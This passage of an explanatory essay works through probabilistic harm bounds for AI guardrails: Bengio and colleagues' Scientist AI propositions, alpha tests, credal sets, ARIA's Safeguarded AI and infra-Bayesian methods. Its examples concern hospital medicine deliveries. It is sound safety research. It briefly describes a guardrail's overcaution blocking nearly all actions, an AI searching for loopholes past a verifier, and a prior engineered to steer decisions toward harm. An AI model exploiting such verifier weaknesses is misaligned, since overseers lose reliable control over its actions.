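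Before that point, the rule can fail. After the first busy day, the products are 0.5 × 0.2% for ordinary demand and 0.5 × 3% for an outbreak, so the rule selects the outbreak and gives a risk of 3%. After seven quiet days, the odds of an outbreak would be about 1 to 17, so ordinary demand would have the larger product and the rule would give a risk of 0.2%. But a real outbreak produces seven quiet days in a row 2.8% of the time, and in those cases the risk given would be 15 times too low.

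After that point, the caution is unnecessary because the most probable theory is the true one, and an operator could read the exact risk from it without multiplying anything. The caution can help only before then, when Proposition 3.3 gives no guarantee.

### Data that depend on earlier data

Hospital demand on one day depends on what happened on earlier days. An epidemic grows from one day to the next, and a system that schedules deliveries changes the records from which it learns. To cover such cases, Bengio and colleagues let each theory assign probabilities to entire histories. The true theory might then never become the most probable. For example, if two theories make different predictions only about the first week, later observations can't help tell them apart.

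The posterior of the true theory is still unlikely ever to fall very far. The proof tracks W = 1 ÷ P_t(τ*), which rises whenever the data lower that posterior. Suppose demand is ordinary and both theories currently have a posterior of 50%, so W is 2. Tomorrow has a 10% chance of being busy, which would cut the posterior of ordinary demand to 20% and raise W to 5. It has a 90% chance of being quiet, which would raise the posterior to 60% and lower W to 5/3. The expected value of W tomorrow is therefore 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/3 = 2, the same as today.

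Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory assigns to an observation z, and m(z) the average probability across all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the true theory by p(z)/m(z), so it multiplies W by m(z)/p(z). To find the expected value of this factor, we weight it by p(z) and sum over the observations that can occur. The p(z) cancels, leaving the sum of m(z) over those observations, which is at most 1. W therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

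In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that if a quantity is never negative, never rises in expectation, and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches k times W₀ is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If a price that never rises in expectation had more than a 5% chance of multiplying by 20, an investor could buy the share, wait to sell until it did, and make a profit on average, which is impossible.

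Ville's inequality gives Proposition 4.2. For any δ between 0 and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

P_t(τ*) ≥ δ × P(τ*) at every time t

Suppose demand is in fact ordinary, the prior probability of that hypothesis was 0.8, and δ is 0.05. Then there is at least a 95% chance that the hypothesis's posterior probability never falls below 4%, however long the system runs. An operator can check it every morning for years without raising the total chance of such a fall above 5%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* that repeated checking can produce overconfident results with ordinary statistical methods.

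The proof's lower bound on the posterior of the true theory is nearly tight. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice, and Bengio and colleagues show by example that no higher lower bound would hold in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives the first observation a 5% chance of being a 1, while a rival theory gives it a 100% chance. After that, both theories predict fair coin flips. If the first observation is a 1, the posterior of the true theory drops to about 0.0505% and stays there, just above the guaranteed lower bound of 0.05%.

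### Two bounds on harm

The floor leads directly to a bound on harm, Proposition 4.3. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

h(τ*) ≤ (the largest value of P_t(τ) × h(τ) over all theories) ÷ (δ × P(τ*))

The true theory is one of those in the comparison, so the largest product is at least P_t(τ*) × h(τ*). The floor means that P_t(τ*) is at least δ × P(τ*), and the inequality follows. Bengio and colleagues call this a weak bound because the denominator is often tiny, which can put the result far above 1. A bound above 1 carries no information because no probability can exceed 1.

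The stronger bound avoids the division. It starts with a list of the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability. The operator picks a number α between 0 and 1. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those above it. The posteriors shrink and the total grows down the list, so once one theory fails, all those below it fail too.

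If α is 1, only the most probable theory passes. A smaller α admits more theories, but always a finite number, even if the list is infinite. For example, if α is 1% and the most probable theory has a posterior of 50%, at most 69 theories can pass.

The total never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. By Proposition 4.2, the posterior of the true theory probably never falls below δ × P(τ*). If the operator chooses an α smaller than δ × P(τ*), the true theory therefore stays in the set at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This is Proposition 4.4. The strong bound, Proposition 4.5, follows at once. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

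h(τ*) ≤ the largest h(τ) among the theories in the set

The proposition is the committee's rule with a precise test for which members to listen to. Its bound holds "for all actions" at once, as long as the true theory is in the set. This matters if the AI that proposes actions is searching for loopholes, because it can't defeat the bound by proposing thousands of delivery plans until an unsafe one passes. It could still exploit mistakes in how a real system estimates the bound, but the proposition assumes there are none.

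An operator also has to count δ as part of the risk. If the verifier permits a delivery only when the bound is at most 1%, and δ is 5%, the overall chance of a shortage could be as high as 6%. To stay within 1% for a single delivery, the operator could set both the threshold and δ at 0.5%. The system incurs δ only once, however long it runs, but it incurs the risk permitted by the threshold with every delivery.

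### A worked example with three theories

Suppose there are three theories of demand, called steady, seasonal and epidemic. Each had a prior of 1/3 before the system updated on its records.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of running out | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Seasonal | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Epidemic | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The posterior average is the sum of the products, 0.111. It isn't a bound, because the true risk is 0.9 if the epidemic theory is right.

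If the operator wants 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the strong bound requires α to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167. All three theories pass the test at that level, and the bound is 0.9. The weak bound is the largest product divided by 0.0167, or 5.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The rule for independent data also gives 0.9, because it uses the theory with the largest product, which is the epidemic theory.

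The operator could lower the bound by raising α. At α = 0.2, the epidemic theory fails the test, because its posterior of 0.1 is less than 0.2 times the total of 1. The seasonal theory still passes, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9. The bound falls to 0.05, less than half the posterior average. But the guarantee requires α to be below δ/3, so δ must be above 0.6, and the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is less than 40%.

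| α | Theories in the set | Strong bound | δ has to exceed | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | Steady, seasonal, epidemic | 0.9 | 0.048 | about 95% |
| 0.099 | Steady, seasonal, epidemic | 0.9 | 0.297 | about 70% |
| 0.2 | Steady, seasonal | 0.05 | 0.6 | below 40% |
| 0.4 | Steady | 0.01 | 1.2 | none |

As the operator accepts less confidence, the bound stays at 0.9 until α passes 0.1, at about 70% confidence, and then drops directly to 0.05. An operator who adjusted α until the bound looked reasonable would lose the guarantee.

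The guaranteed confidence is below 40%, even though the steady and seasonal theories have a combined posterior of 90%. The 90% is correct on average over many cases if nature picks each of the three theories a third of the time, whereas the guarantee in Proposition 4.5 has to hold even if the epidemic theory is true in every case. The guarantee also covers every moment when the operator might check. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, likewise stress that a set with 90% of the posterior doesn't generally contain the truth 90% of the time.

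Only more evidence can legitimately lower the bound at 95% confidence. It would have to reduce the posterior probability of the epidemic theory from 10% to below about 1.7%. If the theory is false, ordinary records might provide enough evidence within weeks. Until then, the verifier has to treat a plan that is probably quite safe as having a 90% risk of harm.

### The bound in a large collection of theories

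With only three theories, the strong bound is noticeably but perhaps tolerably pessimistic. It is far more pessimistic under Scientist AI's prior over all computer programs, which halves a program's probability with every extra bit of length.

Suppose the true theory of a country's medicine supply takes only 100 bits to write down, far fewer than a realistic theory would need. Its prior is then at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so 95% confidence requires α below about 4 × 10⁻³². Suppose a second theory adds the clause "except that the next delivery ends in a shortage" to the true one. If the clause takes 60 bits, the second theory's prior is 2⁻⁶⁰ times that of the true theory, or roughly a billionth of a billionth. Both theories predict every past observation equally well, so no evidence collected so far can reduce that ratio.

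A theory this improbable has no noticeable effect on the posterior average. But if the true theory has a substantial posterior, the altered theory's posterior is still far above the threshold α. The altered theory assigns probability 1 to a shortage, so the strong bound is 1 and the verifier blocks the delivery. If the delivery went ahead and succeeded, it would refute the clause, but a clause naming the next delivery would replace it, and thirty bits are enough to single out any one of a billion deliveries.

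Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as their first open problem. They note that simple theories that wrongly predict harm from harmless actions may remain consistent with even an arbitrarily large dataset. In their small simulation, a very low α made the system reject almost every action.

They suggest letting the system learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The work that introduced the α test provides some evidence for this. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a system that imitates a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to that action. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks the demonstrator to choose.

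In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, the system learned to pick restaurant features for a travel agency's clients, who would quit if the recommendations didn't match their tastes. It considered about half a million models of the travel agent, with an α of 10⁻¹⁴. It consulted the agent on an average of 487 out of 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the system consults less and less often over time for any countable collection of models that includes the right one.

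A tiny α doesn't have to stop a system from acting if the system has someone to ask. The imitator's models make different predictions about what a person would do, and the person can settle that safely by answering. But theories of harm make different predictions about what would happen after an action, so a mentor can refute a theory that predicts disaster only by taking the action, or a similar one, and surviving.

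With an α of 4 × 10⁻³², the limit on the size of the set of plausible theories is above 10³¹, so no computer could check them one by one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They propose training a neural network to search for cautious theories, but if the search misses the most worrying plausible theory, the resulting bound on the probability of harm will be too low.

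### What the proofs assume

The table lists the conditions behind the propositions and what it would take to do without each.

| Assumption | Where the proofs need it | What relaxing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The theories are countable. | All the propositions | A test that works with probability densities |
| Realizability: the true theory has a positive prior. | All the propositions | A guarantee about approximately correct theories, or about a set of models wide enough to cover the truth |
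| The system knows the exact posterior. | All the bounds on harm | A limit on the approximation error, or a test that tolerates it |
| The operator knows the prior of the true theory, or at least a positive lower limit on it. | 4.3 to calculate the bound; 4.4 and 4.5 to choose α | A test that compares each theory with its own prior |
| The data are independent and identically distributed, and no two theories make the same predictions. | 3.1 and 3.3 | Propositions 4.2 to 4.5 already do without this, but they lose the convergence on the truth. |
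| Every theory gives a definite probability of harm. | 3.3, 4.3 and 4.5 | A definition and a record of H that the system can rely on |

An operator who knew the prior probability of the true theory would probably already know the theory. Cohen and colleagues say that the programmers will have to estimate this prior, and that α should be a few orders of magnitude lower. Under a prior that favours brevity, estimating it means guessing the length of the true theory, and an error of 20 bits changes the required α by a factor of about a million.

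An operator can avoid the guess by checking each theory separately and discarding any whose posterior falls below δ times its prior. By Proposition 4.2, the true theory survives this test with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whichever one it is. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that a general version of this test is valid for any prior that gives some weight to every theory. A badly chosen prior makes the surviving set larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

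The test can also give a tighter result. Suppose the epidemic theory has fallen from a prior of 0.6 to a posterior of 0.02, and the other two theories started at 0.2 each. An operator who doesn't know which theory is true has to allow for the smallest prior, so α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the epidemic theory stays in the set. When the theory is compared with its own prior, it needs a posterior of at least 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to stay. Its posterior is only 0.02, so the operator can drop it with the same 95% confidence.

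However, this test makes the overcaution worse when the collection of programs is unlimited. The ratio of a theory's posterior to its prior depends only on how well the theory fits the data, not on its length. A theory with a contrived clause about the next delivery fits the past data as well as the true theory does, so it passes the test even if the clause is a million bits long. The α test at least excludes clauses beyond a certain length.

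**Countable theories.** Many ordinary models have a continuous parameter, such as the chance of a busy day, which could be any number between 0 and 1. If the prior is spread smoothly over that range, each exact value has probability zero, and no positive α is small enough for Proposition 4.5. Engineers could restrict the model to whole percentages, but then the true value would probably lie between two of them, and realizability would fail.

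The test of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas works with probability densities, so it covers continuous models without rounding. Older statistical results also cover continuous models when the data are independent. If the model has a fixed number of parameters and is sufficiently well behaved, the posterior narrows around the true values in proportion to 1/√t. Bengio and colleagues cite these results but don't derive a bound on harm from them. For other models, they call the question of when the posterior converges delicate.

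In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that a system can approach the exact posterior with more computing power alone, without unlimited data. He sees this as a reason to expect such systems to become safer, or their bounds tighter, as they grow more powerful. More computing power can reduce the allowance for approximation error. But the example with three theories has no approximation error, and its bound is still 0.9, which only evidence about epidemics could lower.

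The most important error for the strong bound is understating the posterior of the true theory, because that theory may then drop out of the set. If engineers could show that the system never understates it by more than a factor of ten, dividing α by ten would restore the guarantee but enlarge the set. This fix fails if a network misses the true theory completely, because the theory then gets a probability of zero and no positive α will bring it back.

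Kirschner and colleagues offer a more robust approach. The system makes a forecast before each observation, using whatever approximate weights it has. Afterwards, the operator keeps every theory that assigned the whole record at least δ times the probability that the forecasts assigned it. Ville's inequality again ensures that the operator keeps the true theory with a probability of at least 1 − δ, however poor the forecasts are.

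For example, a crude system might ignore all evidence and always weight ordinary demand and an outbreak equally, so that it forecasts a 25% chance of a busy day every morning. Suppose four of the first ten days are busy. The probability of that record is 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶ under ordinary demand and 0.25⁴ × 0.75⁶ under the system's forecasts. The ratio is 7.6%, so with δ at 5%, ordinary demand stays in the set. If the eleventh day is also busy, the ratio falls to 3.1% and ordinary demand is removed. A worse system that forecast 10% every morning could never eliminate ordinary demand. Its set would be too large, but would still be unlikely to exclude the true theory.

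Kirschner and colleagues prove a similar result for variational inference, a common method of fitting a simpler distribution to a posterior. A poor fit makes the set larger, but the guarantee still holds. With this result, we would not need to prove that a Scientist AI's neural network has learned the right posterior.

Two requirements remain. First, the operator has to calculate exactly how probable each theory made the data. The neural-network estimates of this probability in the 2025 proposal tend to be too low for detailed theories, so the test could wrongly discard them. Second, somebody has to think of each theory before the test can judge it, and the largest h(τ) in the set may belong to a theory that the system has never generated.

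In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues instead handle approximation by adding a safety margin to the Predictor's answers. If the answers are off by at most 0.3 percentage points and the limit on risk is 1%, the system would act only when the estimated risk is below 0.7%. They don't derive the size of the error, and they accept that the Predictor may remain overconfident on some rare queries.

The margin also applies to a different number, the posterior average, which is the Predictor's target. In the example with three theories, this average is 0.111, and a perfect Predictor would return it even if the true risk were 0.9. The main safety theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous according to the posterior, whereas the 2024 propositions concern the risk under the true theory.

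**Realizability.** In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues keep realizability as a formal requirement. They defend it by arguing that causal models can express a great deal when written in natural language, mathematics and code of any length. This makes the collection more likely to contain the true theory. But a complete theory of the world would be extremely long, so its prior would be extremely small, and the α that the strong bound needs would shrink with it. In 2024 they suggested looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong, but they did not work out the mathematics.

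Kirschner and colleagues can weaken the realizability assumption for some restricted classes of model, such as those with random noise that isn't exactly normal but produces extreme values no more often than a normal distribution would. Nobody has a comparable result for theories of how a whole population behaves. If no theory in the collection is true, independent data still push the posterior towards the theories whose predictions are closest overall. But a theory can predict everyday demand almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the chance of running out.

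## One weighted posterior or a set of possible models

A Scientist AI weights its theories by a posterior, so it can always reduce them to a single probability of harm. A modeller who can't justify the weights might prefer to keep an unweighted set of models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wanted world models that could support both approaches for Safeguarded AI, its programme to build guaranteed-safe AI. Whether the models are weighted affects which plans a verifier passes and what happens when every available theory is false.

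### Lower and upper probabilities

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, start from Ellsberg's paradox. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either of the other colours. No single distribution justifies that preference, because green and blue together have probability 2/3, so one of them must be at least as likely as red.

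A *credal set* can represent this kind of ignorance. It is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, where "convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and splits the other 2/3 between green and blue. The set does not make any split more likely than another.

The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. Red's lower and upper probabilities are both 1/3. Green and blue each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3.

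Suppose the chance that a delivery plan ends in a stock-out is between 0.01 and 0.08, and the specification allows at most 0.05. A Bayesian system might assign a posterior of 6/7 to a theory that puts the chance at 0.01 and 1/7 to a theory that puts it at 0.08. Its estimate is 6/7 × 0.01 + 1/7 × 0.08 = 0.02, so the plan passes. A verifier that uses the credal set compares the upper probability, 0.08, with the limit and blocks the plan.

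If the lower probability were above 0.05, the plan would be too risky under every model, and the AI would need a different plan. Here it is 0.01, so more information might be enough to clear the plan.

### Why Safeguarded AI wanted sets as well as probabilities

In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that set out the programme's original aims, Dalrymple (2024) asked for a single framework that covers both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. His main reason is that some ranges of possibilities have no natural probability distribution. For example, suppose a truck travels 120 km at an average speed between 20 and 60 km/h, so the trip takes two to six hours. Treating every speed as equally likely and treating every duration as equally likely both look like neutral ways to express ignorance, but the first gives a 25% chance that the trip takes longer than four hours and the second gives 50%.

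In its call for theory proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA went further and described probability alone as lacking "sufficient epistemological humility". It asked for descriptions that define classes of probabilistic models. A system would count as correct if, for every model in the class, the probability of harm stayed within the level of risk society accepts. ARIA suggested credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining the two sorts of uncertainty. It still wanted probabilities, and warned that it was unlikely to fund approaches that fitted badly with probabilistic or causal modelling.

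Computer scientists call a choice *nondeterministic* if a model leaves it open and gives no probabilities for the options. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people this way, as with the nurse who takes between zero and 15 doses a day. The options can themselves involve chance. One possible pharmacist might double the order 30% of the time after hearing of a shortage, and another might always double it. The verifier has to approve the plan for each of them, so it doesn't need an estimate of how common each type is. This approach is better for modelling people than refrigerators, because people may change their behaviour once they learn how the system responds to it.

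The programme funded several groups to work out the mathematics. Its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists more than 20 theory projects, including one on probability led by Sam Staton at Oxford. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024), which the programme partly supported, presents a logic for programs that mix random choices with open ones. "Demonic" means assuming that the open choices go as badly as possible. The combined framework was still an aim in May 2026. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists the step from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models among the ways the programme hopes to widen what people can formally verify.

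In the framework paper, Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system as one whose guarantee comes from a single world model, a set of world models or a distribution over them, so both a posterior and a credal set qualify.

### When the true theory is missing

Both methods can fail if nobody has thought of the right model. Suppose a system has two theories about late deliveries. Under one, 1% of deliveries arrive too late to prevent a stock-out, and under the other, 10% do. Neither theory lets the rate depend on demand. In reality, the rate is 1% until demand passes a level it has never yet reached. Above that level, depot staff can't load the trucks in time, and 60% of deliveries arrive too late.

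The system starts with equal priors and observes 1,000 deliveries at ordinary demand, ten of which fail. Each failure divides the odds of the 1% theory by 10, and each success multiplies them by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. The final odds are 1.1⁹⁹⁰ ÷ 10¹⁰, or about 10³¹ to 1 in favour of the 1% theory. When demand then passes the critical level, the system still estimates a 1% risk, which is 60 times too low.

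The posterior would also change slowly. With 60% of deliveries failing, the 10% theory would become as probable as the 1% theory only after about 53 more deliveries and about 32 stock-outs. The posterior would then settle on 10%, the closest theory available, which is only a sixth of the true rate.

The α test from the 2024 harm bounds doesn't help. After 1,000 observations, it would discard the 10% theory at any reasonable setting of α, and keeping that theory would still give a bound of only 10%. The guarantee behind the bound requires the true theory to have a positive prior, which it doesn't have here.

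A credal set that contains every constant rate from 1% to 10% does slightly better than the posterior, because it would cover a true constant rate of 3%, whereas the posterior would settle on 1%. But the set doesn't cover the 60% rate during the surge. With a limit of 5%, the verifier would block the delivery during the surge, but it would also have blocked all 1,000 ordinary deliveries. With a limit of 20%, it would allow every delivery, including the one during the surge.

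The set helps only if someone adds the second regime. A modeller could write that the failure rate is 1% for demand up to the highest on record, and that for higher demand it could be anything. The upper probability of failure is then 1% on an ordinary day and 100% during a surge, so the verifier passes the ordinary deliveries and blocks the dangerous one. The modeller doesn't need to know the 60% figure or the level at which the depot fails, but must suspect that high demand could matter. ARIA wanted its modelling language to support this, with separate models for different regimes and random or nondeterministic transitions between them.

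Scientist AI guards against missing theories mainly by covering an enormous range of them. A prior over all computer programs would include one in which the depot fails when overloaded. The system might also have learned about overloaded depots from other countries' records, and so identify a danger that a local team of modellers had missed. However, the 2026 case for the Predictor's accuracy assumes that every future event follows a mechanism that has already operated. That assumption fails if overload has never happened anywhere in the data.

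### How much depends on the prior

Suppose the Bayesian system does include a surge theory. This theory predicts a 1% failure rate up to the highest demand on record. Above that level, it assigns equal probability to every rate from 0% to 100%, which gives an average of 50%. It explains the 1,000 ordinary deliveries exactly as well as the constant 1% theory, so those deliveries can't change the odds between the two. If the surge theory began with a tenth of their combined prior, it still has a tenth of their combined posterior.

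The estimated risk during a surge is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, so a limit of 5% blocks the delivery. If the surge theory had started with a weight of 0.05, the estimate would be about 3.5% and the delivery would go ahead. The decision therefore depends on the surge theory's starting weight, which the 1,000 observations did nothing to inform. A credal set that includes the surge theory blocks the delivery whatever that weight is.

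Small differences in the prior can matter even for theories that the data can tell apart. In the first example, with posteriors of 6/7 and 1/7, multiplying the odds of the riskier theory by eight would raise the estimate from 2% to 5%. Under a prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of length, a three-bit difference in length changes the odds by a factor of eight. Theories' relative lengths can easily shift by that much depending on the language in which they are written.

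Bayesians usually reply that evidence overwhelms the prior, which is true when the theories make different predictions about things the system observes. For example, a few weeks of records would be enough to separate a 1% failure rate from a 10% one. But the prior still matters for rare events and new situations, which are the main reason for wanting a guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong, even if the Predictor approximates that posterior perfectly. They also note that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior steers decisions towards harm. Their safety argument therefore requires that the prior and the data collection serve only to describe what is known. Credal sets have a similar weakness, because a modeller who wants a plan to pass can leave out the model that would block it. An auditor would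 probably spot such manipulation more easily in a short list of models than in a prior over all programs.

### Credal sets and the set of plausible theories

The harm bound in the 2024 paper also takes a worst case over a set of plausible theories, and it is mathematically close to a bound from a credal set. Adding every weighted average of the theories to the set produces a credal set. Its upper probability of harm equals the original bound, because an average can't exceed the largest number that went into it.

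The two methods differ in how models get into the set. The α test admits a theory if its posterior is large enough compared with those ranked above it. A modeller decides what to include in a credal set, and a model can stay in however improbable the data make it look. The table applies each method to the plan whose risk is between 1% and 8%, with a limit of 5%.

| Method | What the verifier considers | Risk it compares with the limit | Verdict |
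|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | Two theories, weighted 6/7 and 1/7 | 2% | Pass |
| α test, α = 0.2 | The 1% theory only | 1% | Pass |
| α test, α = 0.1 | Both theories, unweighted | 8% | Block |
| Credal set | Every risk from 1% to 8% | 8% | Block |

The guarantees also depend on different assumptions. If the true theory has a positive prior and α is small enough, the α test keeps that theory with a stated confidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains that one common reading of a credal set assumes the true distribution lies inside it. This assumption is the credal counterpart of realizability, and it can be easier to satisfy, since a true risk of 4.3% lies between 1% and 8% even if no theory predicts exactly that figure. But it has no confidence level unless the modeller used data to choose the set.

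Using a very small α can be more pessimistic than using a credal set, because it admits contrived theories like the one with a clause about the next delivery. A credal set made by hand wouldn't contain that theory, because no engineer would write it down.

### Combining models and proving things about them

Unweighted sets make safety proofs easier to reuse and extend. If a verifier shows that a plan is safe under every model in a set, the proof also covers every subset. When someone proposes another model, the verifier only has to check that one. Adding a theory to a posterior, by contrast, changes the weights of all the others, so the system has to recalculate the estimate, which may go up or down.

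Sets also let different teams combine their models without agreeing on a joint prior, but the intervals widen as the models grow. In an example from Liell-Cock and Staton, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the probability of reaching the goal is between 0.36 and 0.81.

Uncertainty is harder to handle when two parts of a model share it. Suppose a depot tosses a fair coin to decide whether a truck takes the north road or the south road. One of the roads is closed, and nobody can put a probability on which. The hospital has an 8% chance of running out if the truck takes the closed road and no risk if it takes the open one. The coin has a 50% chance of choosing the closed road, whichever it is, so the risk is exactly 4%.

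The usual mathematics for combining sets of distributions can give a different answer if the model describes the coin toss first. The choice of closed road then comes second and can depend on the toss. In the worst case, the closed road is always the one the truck is on, so the upper probability is 8%, twice what it is when the model describes the choice of road first.

According to Dalrymple, participants at a December 2023 workshop for the ARIA programme asked whether naming the unknowns could solve this problem. Liell-Cock and Staton showed that it could in *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024). If both parts of the model refer to the same named unknown, "which road is closed", it must take the same value in both, and the risk is 4% in either order. If they used different names, they would refer to separate unknowns, and the risk would range from 0% to 8%. Liell-Cock and Staton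 also proved that their method's bounds are never wider than the usual method's, and are sometimes tighter.

Their 2026 paper turns the method into a small programming language and describes how much computation it needs. The exact calculation tries every combination of the unknowns' extreme values, so 20 unknowns need more than a million runs. In general, this growth can't be avoided. A faster method carries intervals through the calculation in a single pass, but it doesn't record which unknowns are shared, so it would return 0% to 8% for the two roads. A third method searches for the worst case by gradient descent, but it can stop at a case that isn't the worst.

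The interval method is the better shortcut for a safety guarantee because its upper probability may be too high but is never too low. It can therefore block a safe plan, but it can't approve a plan that breaks the limit under some model in the set, whereas the search can.

### Usefulness, learning and consistent decisions

The main argument against using a set of models is that it blocks too much. If every unknown is assumed to take its worst value at once, few plans for a national medicine supply would pass, and blocking deliveries can also leave hospitals without medicine. Bengio and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2024 simulation, in which an agent chose between ten actions that could set off an explosion. With a strict limit on risk, a check based on the posterior average prevented every explosion, whereas the α test at low values of α blocked nearly everything. However, the prior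 contained every possible truth, so the simulation showed how much caution can block but didn't test it where it should help most, when the prior omits the truth.

A set of priors can also be too wide for evidence to narrow the range of risks. In the earlier example, a plan's risk was 0.2% under ordinary demand and 3% under an early outbreak. If a modeller allows every prior probability of an outbreak from 0% to 100%, the risk range stays at 0.2% to 3% however many quiet days pass, because evidence can't change a prior of exactly 0% or 100%. To narrow the range, the modeller has to rule out the extreme priors, which still requires some judgement about probability.

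The deepest objection is that worst-case reasoning can lead to inconsistent decisions. In the two-road example, suppose the hospital has a 5% chance of running out if the depot cancels the truck. Sending the truck has a 4% risk, so the depot sends it. Then the driver radios in that the coin chose the north road. The risk is now 8% if that road is closed and zero if it is open, and the verifier has no probability for either case. The upper probability has risen to 8%, so a verifier with a 5% limit recalls the truck. It would also have recalled the truck if the driver had reported the south road.

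The verifier therefore recalls the truck whatever the news is, and the hospital ends up with a 5% risk when it could have had 4%. This was predictable before the coin toss. A single posterior can't behave this way, because its current estimate always equals the probability-weighted average of the possible estimates after the next piece of news, so those estimates can't all be higher than the current one.

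Defenders of credal sets can answer that the ignorance is real. The coin protects the hospital against not knowing which road is closed, but only until it lands. They can also avoid the loss by verifying the complete policy, "send the truck whichever road comes up", and then sticking to it. This fits the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI, in which the specification applies to a policy, but it fits less well with a guardrail that checks actions one at a time.

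### Ways to combine the two

*Robust Bayesian* methods start with a limited set of priors and update each one by Bayes' rule. Suppose experts put the prior probability of an outbreak anywhere between 5% and 50%, and the limit on risk is 1%. The plan's risk is initially between 0.34% and 1.6%, so the verifier blocks it. After 30 days with three busy ones, which is typical of ordinary demand, the risk is close to 0.2% under every prior in the range, and the plan passes without anyone having to settle the disagreement. The method doesn't help with the surge at the depot, because no amount of ordinary data narrows that range.

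Another option is to keep the set of models and give each a rough weight. Dalrymple points to a rule by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung that compares actions by *regret*, the amount by which an action falls short of the best one available under a given model. Suppose the depot's plan has a risk of 1% or 8%, depending on the model, and an alternative has a risk of 5% under both. The plan's largest regret is three percentage points, under the 8% model, while the alternative's is four, under the 1% model. The rule therefore favours the plan, and giving the 8% model a lower weight favours it further. The rule is good for choosing between actions, but it doesn't limit harm, since the chosen plan may still have a risk of 8%.

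Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed with AI safety in mind, directly addresses the inconsistency. Each hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so it can include definite claims about truck speeds, for example, and leave demand open. The truth only has to fit one of these partial descriptions. The theory also goes beyond ordinary credal sets by giving each measure an extra number, the offset (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). ARIA lists Kosoy's research among the projects it funds.

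The offset accounts for what would have happened in the situations that didn't arise, so after the driver reports the north road, the system still counts the case where the coin chose the south road. Let q be the unknown probability that the north road is closed. Continuing contributes ½ × q × 8%, and the offset contributes ½ × (1 − q) × 8%. The total is 4% for every value of q, the same as before the call. Recalling the truck only when it takes the north road would give ½ × 5% plus an offset of up to 4%, for a total of up to 6.5%, so the truck keeps going as planned.

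The 2026 paper applies the approach to agents in a finite setting and, according to its title, achieves better worst-case robustness than classical reinforcement learning. A model of a country's medicine supply would be far larger. The result also depends on the prior again if the system spreads weights over several such hypotheses. If a hypothesis that leaves open the risk during a surge has a weight of 10%, and the constant 1% theory has the rest, the risk during a surge is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. With a weight of 4%, the risk would be just under 5%, and the delivery would pass.

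Dalrymple's thesis describes the combination closest to Scientist AI. A neural network would estimate probabilities by amortised inference, and a separate search would look for the worst values of the nondeterministic variables. For the depot, the network could estimate how quickly trucks travel on an ordinary day, and the search could try a range of failure rates for demand above the highest on record. Dalrymple places this combination at Level 7 for verifiers, the lowest of the three levels the thesis accepts for a guaranteed-safe method. ARIA assigned the work to a machine-learning strand that it later cancelled.

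With this approach, someone still has to decide which variables get probabilities and which stay open. Leaving everything open would block nearly every plan, while giving everything a probability would bring back the dependence on the prior. It would be reasonable to use probabilities where the records cover the conditions in which the plan will run, and open choices elsewhere. A Scientist AI could help by estimating the probabilities and by suggesting possibilities that the modellers had left out, such as an overloaded depot. Its suggestions could be useful even if its probabilities were unreliable, because open choices don't need probabilities.

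## Stating harm in natural language or in formal logic

So far, harm in the delivery example has meant that a hospital runs out of medicine, which software can check by counting doses. But a shortage matters only because patients may suffer, and suffering is much harder to define. In the guaranteed-safe framework, people would ideally define harm in a formal language, but with Scientist AI they can describe it in an ordinary sentence and let the system interpret it.

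### The ladder of specifications

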